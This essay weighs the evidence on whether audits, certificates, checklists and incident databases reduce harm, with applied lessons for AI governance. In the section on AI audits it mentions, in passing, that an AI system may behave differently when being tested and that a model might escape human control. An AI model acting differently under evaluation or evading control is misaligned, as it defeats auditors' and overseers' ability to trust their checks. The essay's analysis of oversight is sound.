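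*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), a newer review, seems far more favourable and reports that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies. One of the 13, from Switzerland, recorded a rise, so the 12 must include the Ontario study, where the decrease was not statistically significant. The two reviews therefore disagree partly about whether to count such decreases.

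Selective publication also distorts the evidence. Of 101 Ontario hospitals that adopted the checklist, six then had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. By chance alone, about five would show a significant change in one direction or the other. If each hospital had studied only itself, the six with fewer complications would have been more likely to publish.

The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the list prevents complications when teams use all of it. Its headline improvement of 8.4 percentage points excludes operations in which staff skipped part or all of the list, but including them reduces it only to 7.5 points. The evidence on deaths in rich countries is less clear. Even Ontario's data are compatible with a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death, or with a slight rise. If the small observed fall was real, the list saved one life in roughly every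 1,700 operations. That would easily justify the few minutes it takes, but an effect that small is hard to detect even among 200,000 patients.

Where safety-washing is concerned, Ontario's compliance figures are more troubling than its death rate. Either surgical teams were not really using a checklist that works, or they were using it and it made little difference there. In both cases the province published compliance figures close to 100%, which a patient would reasonably have taken as good news. South Carolina later tried a different approach. According to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, hospitals there could volunteer for a twelve-part programme, designed on the view that the checklist works only if surgical teams change their behaviour.

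### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Audits, like checklists, depend on the people who carry them out. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high potential for pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Until researchers intervened, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules contained safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI audit law. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

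These safeguards did little. A plant could buy an audit report for as little as \$200 to \$300, less than the cost of sampling and laboratory analysis, so some auditors were evidently inventing readings. The regulator thought the reports useless and barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system, which changed four things:

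1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20%.
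4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the agency made the same unannounced checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement must have come from the arrangement and not from differences in skill or character. This supports the critics' prediction that auditors who depend on their clients for work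 report too favourably, and is hard to reconcile with the view that professional pride keeps them honest.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions at plants under the new system had dropped by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions. The dirtiest plants improved most. They also risked the harshest penalties, including closure, which the regulator kept for the worst offenders. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because they reached an official who could act on them.

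The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year. Rechecks may also have had a strong effect, even though each plant had only a 20% chance of one. If a team audits 15 plants, the maximum under Gujarat's rules, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. An auditor who lies routinely will therefore almost certainly be caught, though one who lies about a single plant may not be. The researchers warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries.

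### What carries over to AI

The lesson about auditors is the easiest to apply to AI, because companies usually choose and pay their AI auditors too. The Gujarat experiment suggests that training those auditors better, or giving them a code of conduct, would not be enough. Under the EU's new arrangement for certain high-risk systems, the Commission will assign the assessor, as in the Gujarat reform, but the provider will still pay the assessor directly. Nobody knows whether assignment alone would have worked in Gujarat. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose re-examining a random sample of New York's audited hiring tools, which would add something like the rechecks in the Gujarat reform.

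Rechecking an audit can be easier for software than for chimney emissions. Emissions vary from week to week, so an honest auditor and an honest rechecker may get different readings. A second auditor who has the same version of a hiring tool and the same applicants' data should get nearly the same impact ratios, and a first auditor who had used random numbers instead would have no good explanation for the difference. But the rechecker needs access to both the tool and the data, which vendors often refuse. A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

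Rechecks work less well when there is no agreed measurement to repeat. Gujarat's auditors reported quantities of named pollutants, and the law set a limit for each. If one evaluator reports that an advanced model is unlikely to escape human control and a second disagrees, neither has an instrument that would settle it. Nobody could pay evaluators for accuracy without a way to establish which of them was right. Truthful reports also need consequences if they are to change behaviour. New York's law sets no failing result, so even honest audits there might change employers' behaviour much less than honest readings changed that of Gujarat's dirtiest plants.

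Surgical checklists are a looser comparison. The WHO list covers common errors that surgeons have understood for decades, such as giving antibiotics late, and most of the harm appears within 30 days. A few AI failures are similar. If the vendor of a hospital's patient-sorting software keeps forgetting to calculate separate error rates for women, a checklist item could fix that, and AI fairness checklists designed with practitioners include such prompts. But a surgical team performs much the same operation hundreds of times, while an AI team may change its product every month, so a checklist written last year may not cover the product's current faults.

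The rarer a harm is, the more people a trial needs to detect a reduction in it. Suppose the software misses 20% of heart attacks, and a better procedure at the vendor would halve that rate. If 2% of emergency patients are having a heart attack, researchers would need roughly 10,000 patients with the procedure and 10,000 without it to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. A few large hospitals could manage that. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, detecting a halving would take about 4.7 million users in each group. These are minimum figures, because a vendor's procedure affects all its customers at once, so a convincing trial would also need many vendors or product teams.

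A large technology company has many product teams, so it could copy the Norwegian design by introducing a fairness or safety checklist to them in random order. Someone outside the teams would have to count the errors, using records the teams couldn't edit. Otherwise, the company might learn only that teams with a checklist write better reports. Delayed harms would be harder to count. If a chatbot makes some users emotionally dependent over two years, the developer will have replaced the model several times before the harm is clear. Where people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do about fairness, a trial can measure a checklist's effect under each definition but can't show which definition is right.

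No trial can measure how well a procedure prevents a disaster that has never happened. But researchers could plant known faults in a model, give only some teams the procedure, and count the faults each team finds. This would test the procedure only against faults somebody had already thought of, and the surgical checklist is also limited to such faults.

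## Whether certified organisations have fewer accidents

Firms choose whether to apply for a certificate, so researchers can rarely test certification with an experiment. Instead, they have compared firms that chose certification with firms that didn't, in workplace safety, website privacy and computer security.

A certificate can help buyers, such as a hospital choosing between two vendors, identify organisations that were already safer. It can also make organisations safer, which matters more to a government that wants to reduce harm by rewarding certification. A certificate that only identifies safer firms prevents harm only when it leads buyers to choose them.

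### Workplace injuries in the United States

The closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 is OHSAS 18001, a 1999 management-system standard for health and safety at work, which ISO 45001 later replaced. Like the AI standard, OHSAS 18001 prescribes procedures rather than results.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers must answer. In *The Future in Focus* (2022), a podcast about an earlier version of the study from LRQA, which sells certification, the chair of ISO's workplace safety committee says that ten certification bodies supplied details of just over 1,300 American certifications. The main comparison covered only about 300 sites, according to *Management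 standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* by BSI, which also sells certification.

Safer sites were more likely to seek the certificate. In the earlier version of the study, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a site would become certified within the next two years. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification itself reduced total cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

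To separate the selection effect from the effect of certification, they used propensity score matching. This method estimates how likely each site was to certify, given what researchers know about it beforehand, and pairs each certified site with an uncertified one that had been about equally likely to do so. The researchers then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. Suppose the average numbers of cases per site were:

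| Sites | Cases a year before | Cases a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 10 | 7.2 |
| Matched, uncertified | 10 | 9.0 |
| All uncertified | 12 | 10.8 |

The certified sites had 7.2 cases, 20% fewer than the 9 at the matched sites, which show what would probably have happened without the certificate. Two simpler comparisons overstate the reduction. After certification, the certified sites had 33% fewer cases than all the others, but they were safer to begin with. Their own cases fell by 28%, but injuries were falling everywhere.

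Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. If a factory hires a manager who cares about safety, the manager may apply for the certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year. The factory's earlier injury record would look like that of the uncertified factory it was matched with, so researchers would attribute any drop in injuries from the new machines to the certificate.

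Employers also report the injuries themselves. David Michaels, who once ran the American workplace safety regulator, cites the bureau's own estimate that its survey captures between 40% and 70% of workplace injuries. If certified sites went from recording 70% of their injuries to recording 56%, recorded cases would fall by 20% even if no one were safer. But a site with a new management system may instead keep better records, in which case the true benefit would be larger than 20%.

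### Denmark, Spain and Iran

A large Danish study found the same selection effect but no improvement after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces had 14% fewer severe accidents than the others two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it.

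Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have improved while they prepared for the certificate. If so, certification did some good, but earlier than the study could detect. The difference between countries is still hard to dismiss. A further fall of 20% after certification would have taken the Danish accident rate from 86% of the comparison group's to about 69%, which is below the study's plausible range of 75% to 97% for the third year, although the starting figure is uncertain too. The Danish study counted severe accidents and the American one counted all cases, but this isn't enough to explain the difference, because the Danish researchers found no improvement in all reportable accidents either.

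Some of the certified workplaces may have done little more than the paperwork. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found a small group of certified ones with many safety procedures but little prevention. This looks like decoupling, though most of the certified workplaces didn't fit that pattern.

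In Spain, certified firms were often in the most dangerous industries. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2018) used interviews with managers at 5,147 firms. About 45% of building firms had the certificate, compared with 29% in public administration and education. This is compatible with the American result, because certification can be more common in dangerous industries even if the safer firms within each industry are the ones that apply.

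In one study, certified Spanish firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 62, but industry and size explained more of the variation than certification did. Certified firms also had a higher rate of fatal accidents, 0.59 compared with 0.05, but the averages appear to count every firm equally, so a single death at a ten-person firm would raise the rate for all 1,898 certified firms by about 0.05. The study looked at only one point in time, so it can't show whether any firm improved.

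The smallest study, *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015), followed six manufacturers in one Iranian province from 1999 to 2009. Three were certified, and the study found no overall benefit from certification. At one certified company, injuries fell from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees a year before certification to 4.9 afterwards, but they hardly changed at the other two. The fall at that one company may not be due to certification, because its rate was already falling and the rate at one uncertified company fell from 10.9 to 3.5 in four years. With only three companies in each group, the study could have missed a real effect of 20%.

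### Star ratings and hidden deaths

South Africa's NOSA scheme rated workplaces from one to five stars. Auditors scored a company's safety programme, but the company also needed a low enough rate of injuries that caused workers to miss work. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, asked rated manufacturers about their injuries from 1997 to 1999. They reported 107 permanently disabling injuries, compared with the 419 expected at the national rate for manufacturing.

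The rated companies reported 74% fewer disabling injuries than expected but only 23% fewer deaths (29 against an expected 37.6), and the shortfall in deaths could be due to chance. Injuries and deaths may have different causes, as Hedlund suggests, or the national figures may be wrong. It is also easier to leave an injury off a form than a death. The survey had no control group, and companies with low ratings were less likely to answer it.

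The auditors usually looked only at the previous 365 days. Hedlund describes a safety officer who concealed the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse until the deaths fell outside that period. Companies that said they could hide a sensitive problem from the auditors tended to have a worse attitude to safety, but they didn't have significantly fewer stars. Including results in the criteria makes a certificate more meaningful, but it also gives companies a reason to hide bad results.

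### The privacy seal that attracted the wrong sites

TRUSTe, an American company, sold a seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the Harvard economist Benjamin Edelman (not the sociologist Lauren Edelman) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose robots gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The robots also installed each site's downloads on isolated virtual computers and looked for spyware.

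Among about half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor judged 50 of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, did better. The expected numbers are:

| Out of 1,000 sites with | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe's seal | 54 | 946 |
| No TRUSTe seal | 25 | 975 |
| BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 10 | 990 |

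Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine, but they were about twice as likely to be bad as sites chosen without regard to the seal. The BBBOnLine figure is much less certain, because it comes from 3 bad sites out of 287, when about 7 would be expected at the general rate. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was unfavourable, though that too could be chance.

A seal should raise a shopper's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, because about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones.

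Economists call the likely cause adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while a site that plans to send junk mail may gain a lot. If both can get the seal by paying a fee and describing their own practices, the junk mailer has more reason to apply. The certifier also earns money only from the sites it accepts.

People may go on trusting such a seal because of the reputable sites that had it first, which could explain why it doesn't become worthless and disappear. The seal's history fits this explanation. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% because it includes less popular sites.) Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is only approximate.

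#### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every applicant that earned it had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes condemned sites unfairly. Edelman had named four offensive sites. TRUSTe said that two had left the programme, one had never been in it but was on the public list by mistake, and the fourth still had the seal but would have to submit its software for a new kind of test.

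The objection to SiteAdvisor has some merit, particularly since Edelman was on its advisory board. TRUSTe's rules for websites did not limit how much email a site sent or ban spyware in its downloads, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But a visitor who saw a seal of trust would hardly expect spyware, much like the hospital that takes a data-security certificate as reassurance about heart attacks. Unfair verdicts could explain the gap between the groups only if TRUSTe's members received them more often. The most likely reason for that would be that members ran more complex sites with more to test. Edelman checked this and found that TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse.

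In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that the two sites that had left should never have received the seal, and that one had kept it for at least eight months and the other for more than thirteen.

The FTC (2015) later approved a final settlement of its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid \$200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said it had reviewed companies in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Most of the missed reviews came after Edelman collected the data, so they can't explain the 2006 result.

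### Britain's certificate for computer security

Cyber Essentials is a British government certificate for organisations that use five sets of technical controls against common cyberattacks. For the basic version, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body checks its answers. The Plus version also requires an independent tester to examine the organisation's systems.

The government's best-known evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's anniversary, the cybersecurity minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme helps. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, a leaflet from the government's cybersecurity agency, NCSC, gives the same figure under the heading "92% more resilient". Both documents come from bodies that run or promote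 the scheme.

Suppose that 25 of every 1,000 uncertified organisations make an insurance claim in a year, compared with 2 of every 1,000 certified ones. The certified group makes 92% fewer claims, but this doesn't make it 92% more resilient, because 975 of every 1,000 uncertified organisations also made no claim. Claims also undercount attacks, because some victims never notice an attack or never claim.

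Selection is a bigger problem, because certified organisations may well have been more careful than the rest beforehand. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, just over 31,000 of Britain's more than 5 million eligible organisations had the certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1%. An earlier figure from the cybersecurity agency, 80% fewer claims, came from comparing organisations with the same insurance policy, but those organisations may still have differed in other ways. But many organisations certify because a customer's contract requires it, so caution isn't the only thing that distinguishes them.

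Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, doesn't settle whether certified organisations have fewer incidents. It surveyed 606 organisations that had held the certificate at some point and 516 that never had. It did not match the two groups in detail, and it did not try to count successful attacks, partly because victims are reluctant to disclose them. It mostly reports opinions. For instance, 82% of users were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Of those asked whether they had seen fewer incidents since using the certificate to manage suppliers, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell.

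The evidence for the controls themselves is better. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation in which the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. The certificate should therefore help an organisation that would not otherwise use the controls. But users thought it highly likely that they would have used the controls without the certificate. Insurers could learn more by comparing organisations that certified only because a contract required it with similar organisations that had no such contract.

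### What the better schemes had in common

A certificate can identify safer organisations even when its standard, like OHSAS 18001, requires no particular result. A factory that already investigates its accidents and trains its staff needs to do much less to satisfy an auditor than a factory that does neither. Certification therefore costs careful firms less, which is Spence's condition for a signal to be informative. By contrast, TRUSTe's seal required little more of a careless site than a fee of up to \$7,999 a year and some changes to its policies.

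Checks of this kind are expensive and slow. BBBOnLine required applicants to join a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and its staff reviewed them in detail. It developed a backlog, issued only 631 privacy certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so it could certify many more. A company that sells AI certificates "in days" has a method closer to TRUSTe's.

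Refusing applicants helps only if the certifier can tell which ones to refuse. TRUSTe turned away 12% of applicants, but the sites it certified were still worse than average as a group. It also rarely acted on later evidence. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices.

It also matters whether outsiders can count the harm. American employers must report injuries, so researchers could check whether certified sites were safer. Website visitors had no count until SiteAdvisor built one. A count doesn't make a certificate reliable, as the South African deaths show, but without one a bad certificate can keep its reputation for a long time. But these schemes differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much each feature contributed.

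### What this means for AI certificates

None of these studies tested an AI certificate. They make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 will attract companies that are already more careful, if auditors examine real work. They are much weaker evidence that it will reduce harm, because the American and Danish studies had conflicting results for a standard of the same type.

The AI standard may also have less effect. A factory that injures its workers loses their labour and may pay more for insurance, so its managers have their own reasons to make the safety system work. A software vendor may face no such losses when its product fails to detect a heart attack.

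To test the AI standard in the same way, researchers would need to know which products each certificate covers. They would also need to count the harm from certified and uncertified products, both before and after certification. For the patient-sorting software, hospitals could count the heart attacks that each vendor's product ranked too low. There has also been little time to collect data, because ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in 2023. The American researchers had injury data for 17 years after OHSAS 18001 was published.

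Insurers who cover AI agents could compare claims sooner, but the comparison would have the same selection problem as the one for Cyber Essentials. Certification bodies could help by giving researchers their client lists, as ten did for the American study. Hospitals would have to agree on how to count missed heart attacks, and start counting before their vendors get certified.

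## What AI incident records can and cannot show

Researchers could compare certified and uncertified workplaces in the United States because employers there have to report injuries. Nobody keeps a comparable count for AI. The closest substitutes are a few public databases of AI incidents, drawn mainly from news reports, which are useful for learning what goes wrong. Some researchers and consultants also use incident records and surveys to argue that good governance makes AI safer, but that is much harder to establish.

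### How the databases get their entries

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that aviation became safe by studying every failure, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody recorded them. The database had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to the slides for McGregor's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Several reports can describe one incident. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide which reports qualify.

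The OECD uses language models instead of editors to identify and classify AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups articles about the same event. One model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The software gathers articles on an event for only four days, so the monitor is likely to treat coverage published a month later as a new event.

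The automated method finds far more entries, some of them odd. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. One hazard was a warning by the head of the Australian bank ANZ about job cuts. Another was an argument between a cryptocurrency founder and an investor over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin.

### What counts as an incident

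In July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions and found that they still differed, especially on whether an incident requires actual harm.

| Definition | What it covers | Does harm have to happen? | Who reports |
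|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | No | Anyone |
| OECD incident | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Yes (hazards are separate) | Software that reads the news |
| AIAAIC, another public database | A public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm | No | Anyone |
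| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights, among others | Yes | The system's provider |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and some deception by a model | Not for deception | Developers of the most advanced models |

Suppose a hospital's patient-sorting software ranks a heart attack as minor, and a nurse notices in time. The AI Incident Database could accept this as a near harm, but it would not be a serious incident under the EU's law. Once the EU's reporting duty applies, the provider would have ten days to report a death caused by the ranking as a serious incident. California's law would not cover even the death, because it concerns catastrophes and the most advanced models.

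Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how to count repeated or widespread harm. In 2026 the AI Incident Database created one entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. It created two for scammers who reportedly used AI images of missing dogs to seek money from two Florida households. Both decisions are reasonable, but a count of entries gives the two attempted frauds twice the weight of the more than 8,000 reported bans.

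### Why companies rarely contribute

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but after eight years they have shared very little. Companies know most about why their systems fail, but anyone who sues them can use a written account of a harm against them. McGregor thinks this risk has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. Governments collect data on security flaws fairly easily, but it is politically harder to collect data that could expose powerful companies to liability. A bill introduced in Congress in June, H.R. 9333, would define the relevant terms and create a path to federal reporting.

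McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could prevent a good deal of harm, but outsiders still could not count the incidents or check whether the company had fixed anything.

Even a company willing to report incidents misses some of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Industries such as aviation collect reports of near misses, which are more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults. AI has no widely adopted system for collecting such reports.

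### What the yearly counts show

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TechRound reports 346 for 2025, citing a tally by the news site Cybernews. The difference may only reflect when each count was made, because editors keep adding old cases. In mid-2026, for example, they added a 2021 Maryland arrest in which police had allegedly relied on face recognition. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

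The number of new entries also depends on what editors choose to look for. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for those months, and 148 between May and July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton's later *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) explains that reports of fake election videos there led to a search of older local coverage. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

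A yearly count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

The incident count for 2025 was 55% higher than for 2024. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, and the same share of harms reached the database, harms per use fell by 22%. If they used it only a quarter more, harms per use rose by 24%. Either figure could be wrong if journalists also became more interested in AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this compares them with the number of stories about AI, not with how much people used it.

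The totals are also a poor guide to whether companies' safety procedures work, because many incidents are deliberate misuse by outsiders. Of the 346 incidents in Cybernews's tally, 179 involved deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images, and finds that the share people cause on purpose has risen every year since 2021. A better audit of hospital software would not have prevented the deepfake scams. If that software missed a heart attack, the case would probably never enter a database, because neither the patient's family nor a journalist would know that software had played a part.

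### A study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of the required safeguards in cases where AI systems failed. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept only those from 2020 to 2026. They then removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring a released system, which left 480 incidents.

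The study automatically checked each incident against nine provisions from the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It searched the news reports for keywords and used the database's own fields, such as how the problem came to light. For each provision that applied, it rated the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence to judge.

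| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Reporting of serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it applied to |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST, Manage) | Present in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal (NIST, Manage) | Present in 57.5% |
| Data-protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Evidence in 0.4% |

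Companies usually withdrew a system only after it had caused harm and under outside pressure. Of the 219 incidents the GDPR applied to, 92.2% had too little evidence to judge compliance. Mumtaz and colleagues call the failures systemic, partly because 47 of the 480 incidents were non-compliant under at least two of the three frameworks, but that is only about one incident in ten.

Their most striking result concerns who discovered the problem. The company's own monitoring had detected 24 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought the other 456 to light. Under Article 72, 87.5% of the first group counted as at least partially compliant, compared with 5.3% of the second. The percentages correspond to these numbers:

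| Who detected the incident | At least partially compliant | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's monitoring | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Outsiders | 24 | 432 | 456 |

Mumtaz and colleagues say internal monitoring plausibly contributes directly to better compliance. They suggest that companies able to make only one improvement should start there.

### Why the gap is partly built in

The coding rule for Article 72 combined monitoring keywords with the method of detection. The rule therefore made an incident more likely to count as compliant with the monitoring duty if the company had detected it itself, even if the company's monitoring was no better in any other way.

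The rule did not settle every case, since three internally detected incidents did not count as compliant and 24 that were not detected internally did. But Mumtaz and colleagues don't explain how much weight detection had, so readers can't remove its effect from the results. Their statistical test shows that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, although it doesn't rule out the coding as the cause.

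The results for NIST's framework give a rough idea of how much the coding may matter. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8% had high or moderate alignment with the framework, compared with 58.1% of the rest. That ratio is under 2, while the ratio for Article 72 is about 17. The NIST measure isn't independent of detection either, because one of its items covers evidence of monitoring. A company that finds a fault itself is also likely to tell reporters about its monitoring, which puts the keywords used for coding in the article.

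The 77.1% figure has different problems. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention the vendor's monitoring plan, so its absence from the article is weak evidence that no plan existed. The keyword search can also credit a company with safeguards it lacked. The search for accountability structures used words about investigations, which could match a police investigation of the company. Nobody has compared the automated coding with experts' judgements of the same incidents, a step Mumtaz and colleagues recommend for future work.

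None of the 480 incidents is likely to have breached Article 72. Its monitoring duty does not yet appear to cover any systems. When it does, it will apply only to high-risk systems within the law's reach, whereas the database includes incidents from around the world. NIST's framework is voluntary, so nobody can be in breach of it. Mumtaz and colleagues say they are not making legal findings, but most readers will take "non-compliant" as one.

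The reported 0.4% for impact assessments is even weaker evidence. It seems to mean two of all 480 incidents, including 261 to which the GDPR didn't apply, since one of the other 219 would be 0.5%. Companies also don't have to publish these assessments. The study does support the more modest conclusion that when an AI failure reaches the news, the public can rarely find out whether anyone was monitoring the system.

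### Why incidents alone can't show prevention

Even perfect coding would not show whether monitoring prevents harm, because the study included only systems that had failed. Suppose 10,000 hospital systems are in use and 100 have a serious incident in a year, 20 of them among monitored systems and 80 among unmonitored ones. This looks like a good argument for monitoring, but everything depends on how many systems had monitoring in the first place:

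| Monitored systems in use | Incident rate with monitoring | Incident rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 4.0% | 0.8% |

An incident database could contain the same 100 incidents whether monitoring prevents most harm, does nothing or makes matters worse. However large the database is, it can't show which of these is true.

Larger samples of incidents can still be useful for studying responses to AI failures. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, gathered 9,705 entries from three databases and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. The responses ranged from product restrictions to lawsuits, compensation and denial. But the data can't show whether companies did what they announced or whether it reduced harm. A promise to improve monitoring would count as a response even if the company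 never kept it, so the records can include safety-washing.

### The study that would answer the question

To test a safety control, such as a monthly check of error rates for women and men separately, researchers would need to compare similar hospital systems with and without it. Ideally, they would choose at random which systems got it first. All the hospitals would have to report the same events under the same rules, and researchers would need to know how many patients each system had sorted. Without that count, a busy hospital might look dangerous only because it uses the software more.

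The study would also have to be very large. Suppose 1% of systems have a serious incident each year, and the control cuts this to 0.8%. That is a fall of a fifth, the same proportion as the estimated fall in injuries at American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001. The usual formula for the number of systems needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

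where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two incident rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the control does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the effect if it is real. With these rates, *n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.007936) / 0.000004, or about 35,000 systems per group.

With 35,000 systems in each group, researchers would expect 350 incidents without the control and 280 with it. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the two groups by about 25, so a difference of 70 would stand out. With 1,000 systems in each group they would expect 10 and 8, which nobody could tell from luck. The same formula gives these numbers for other rates:

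| Rate without the control | Rate with it | Systems needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 350,000 |

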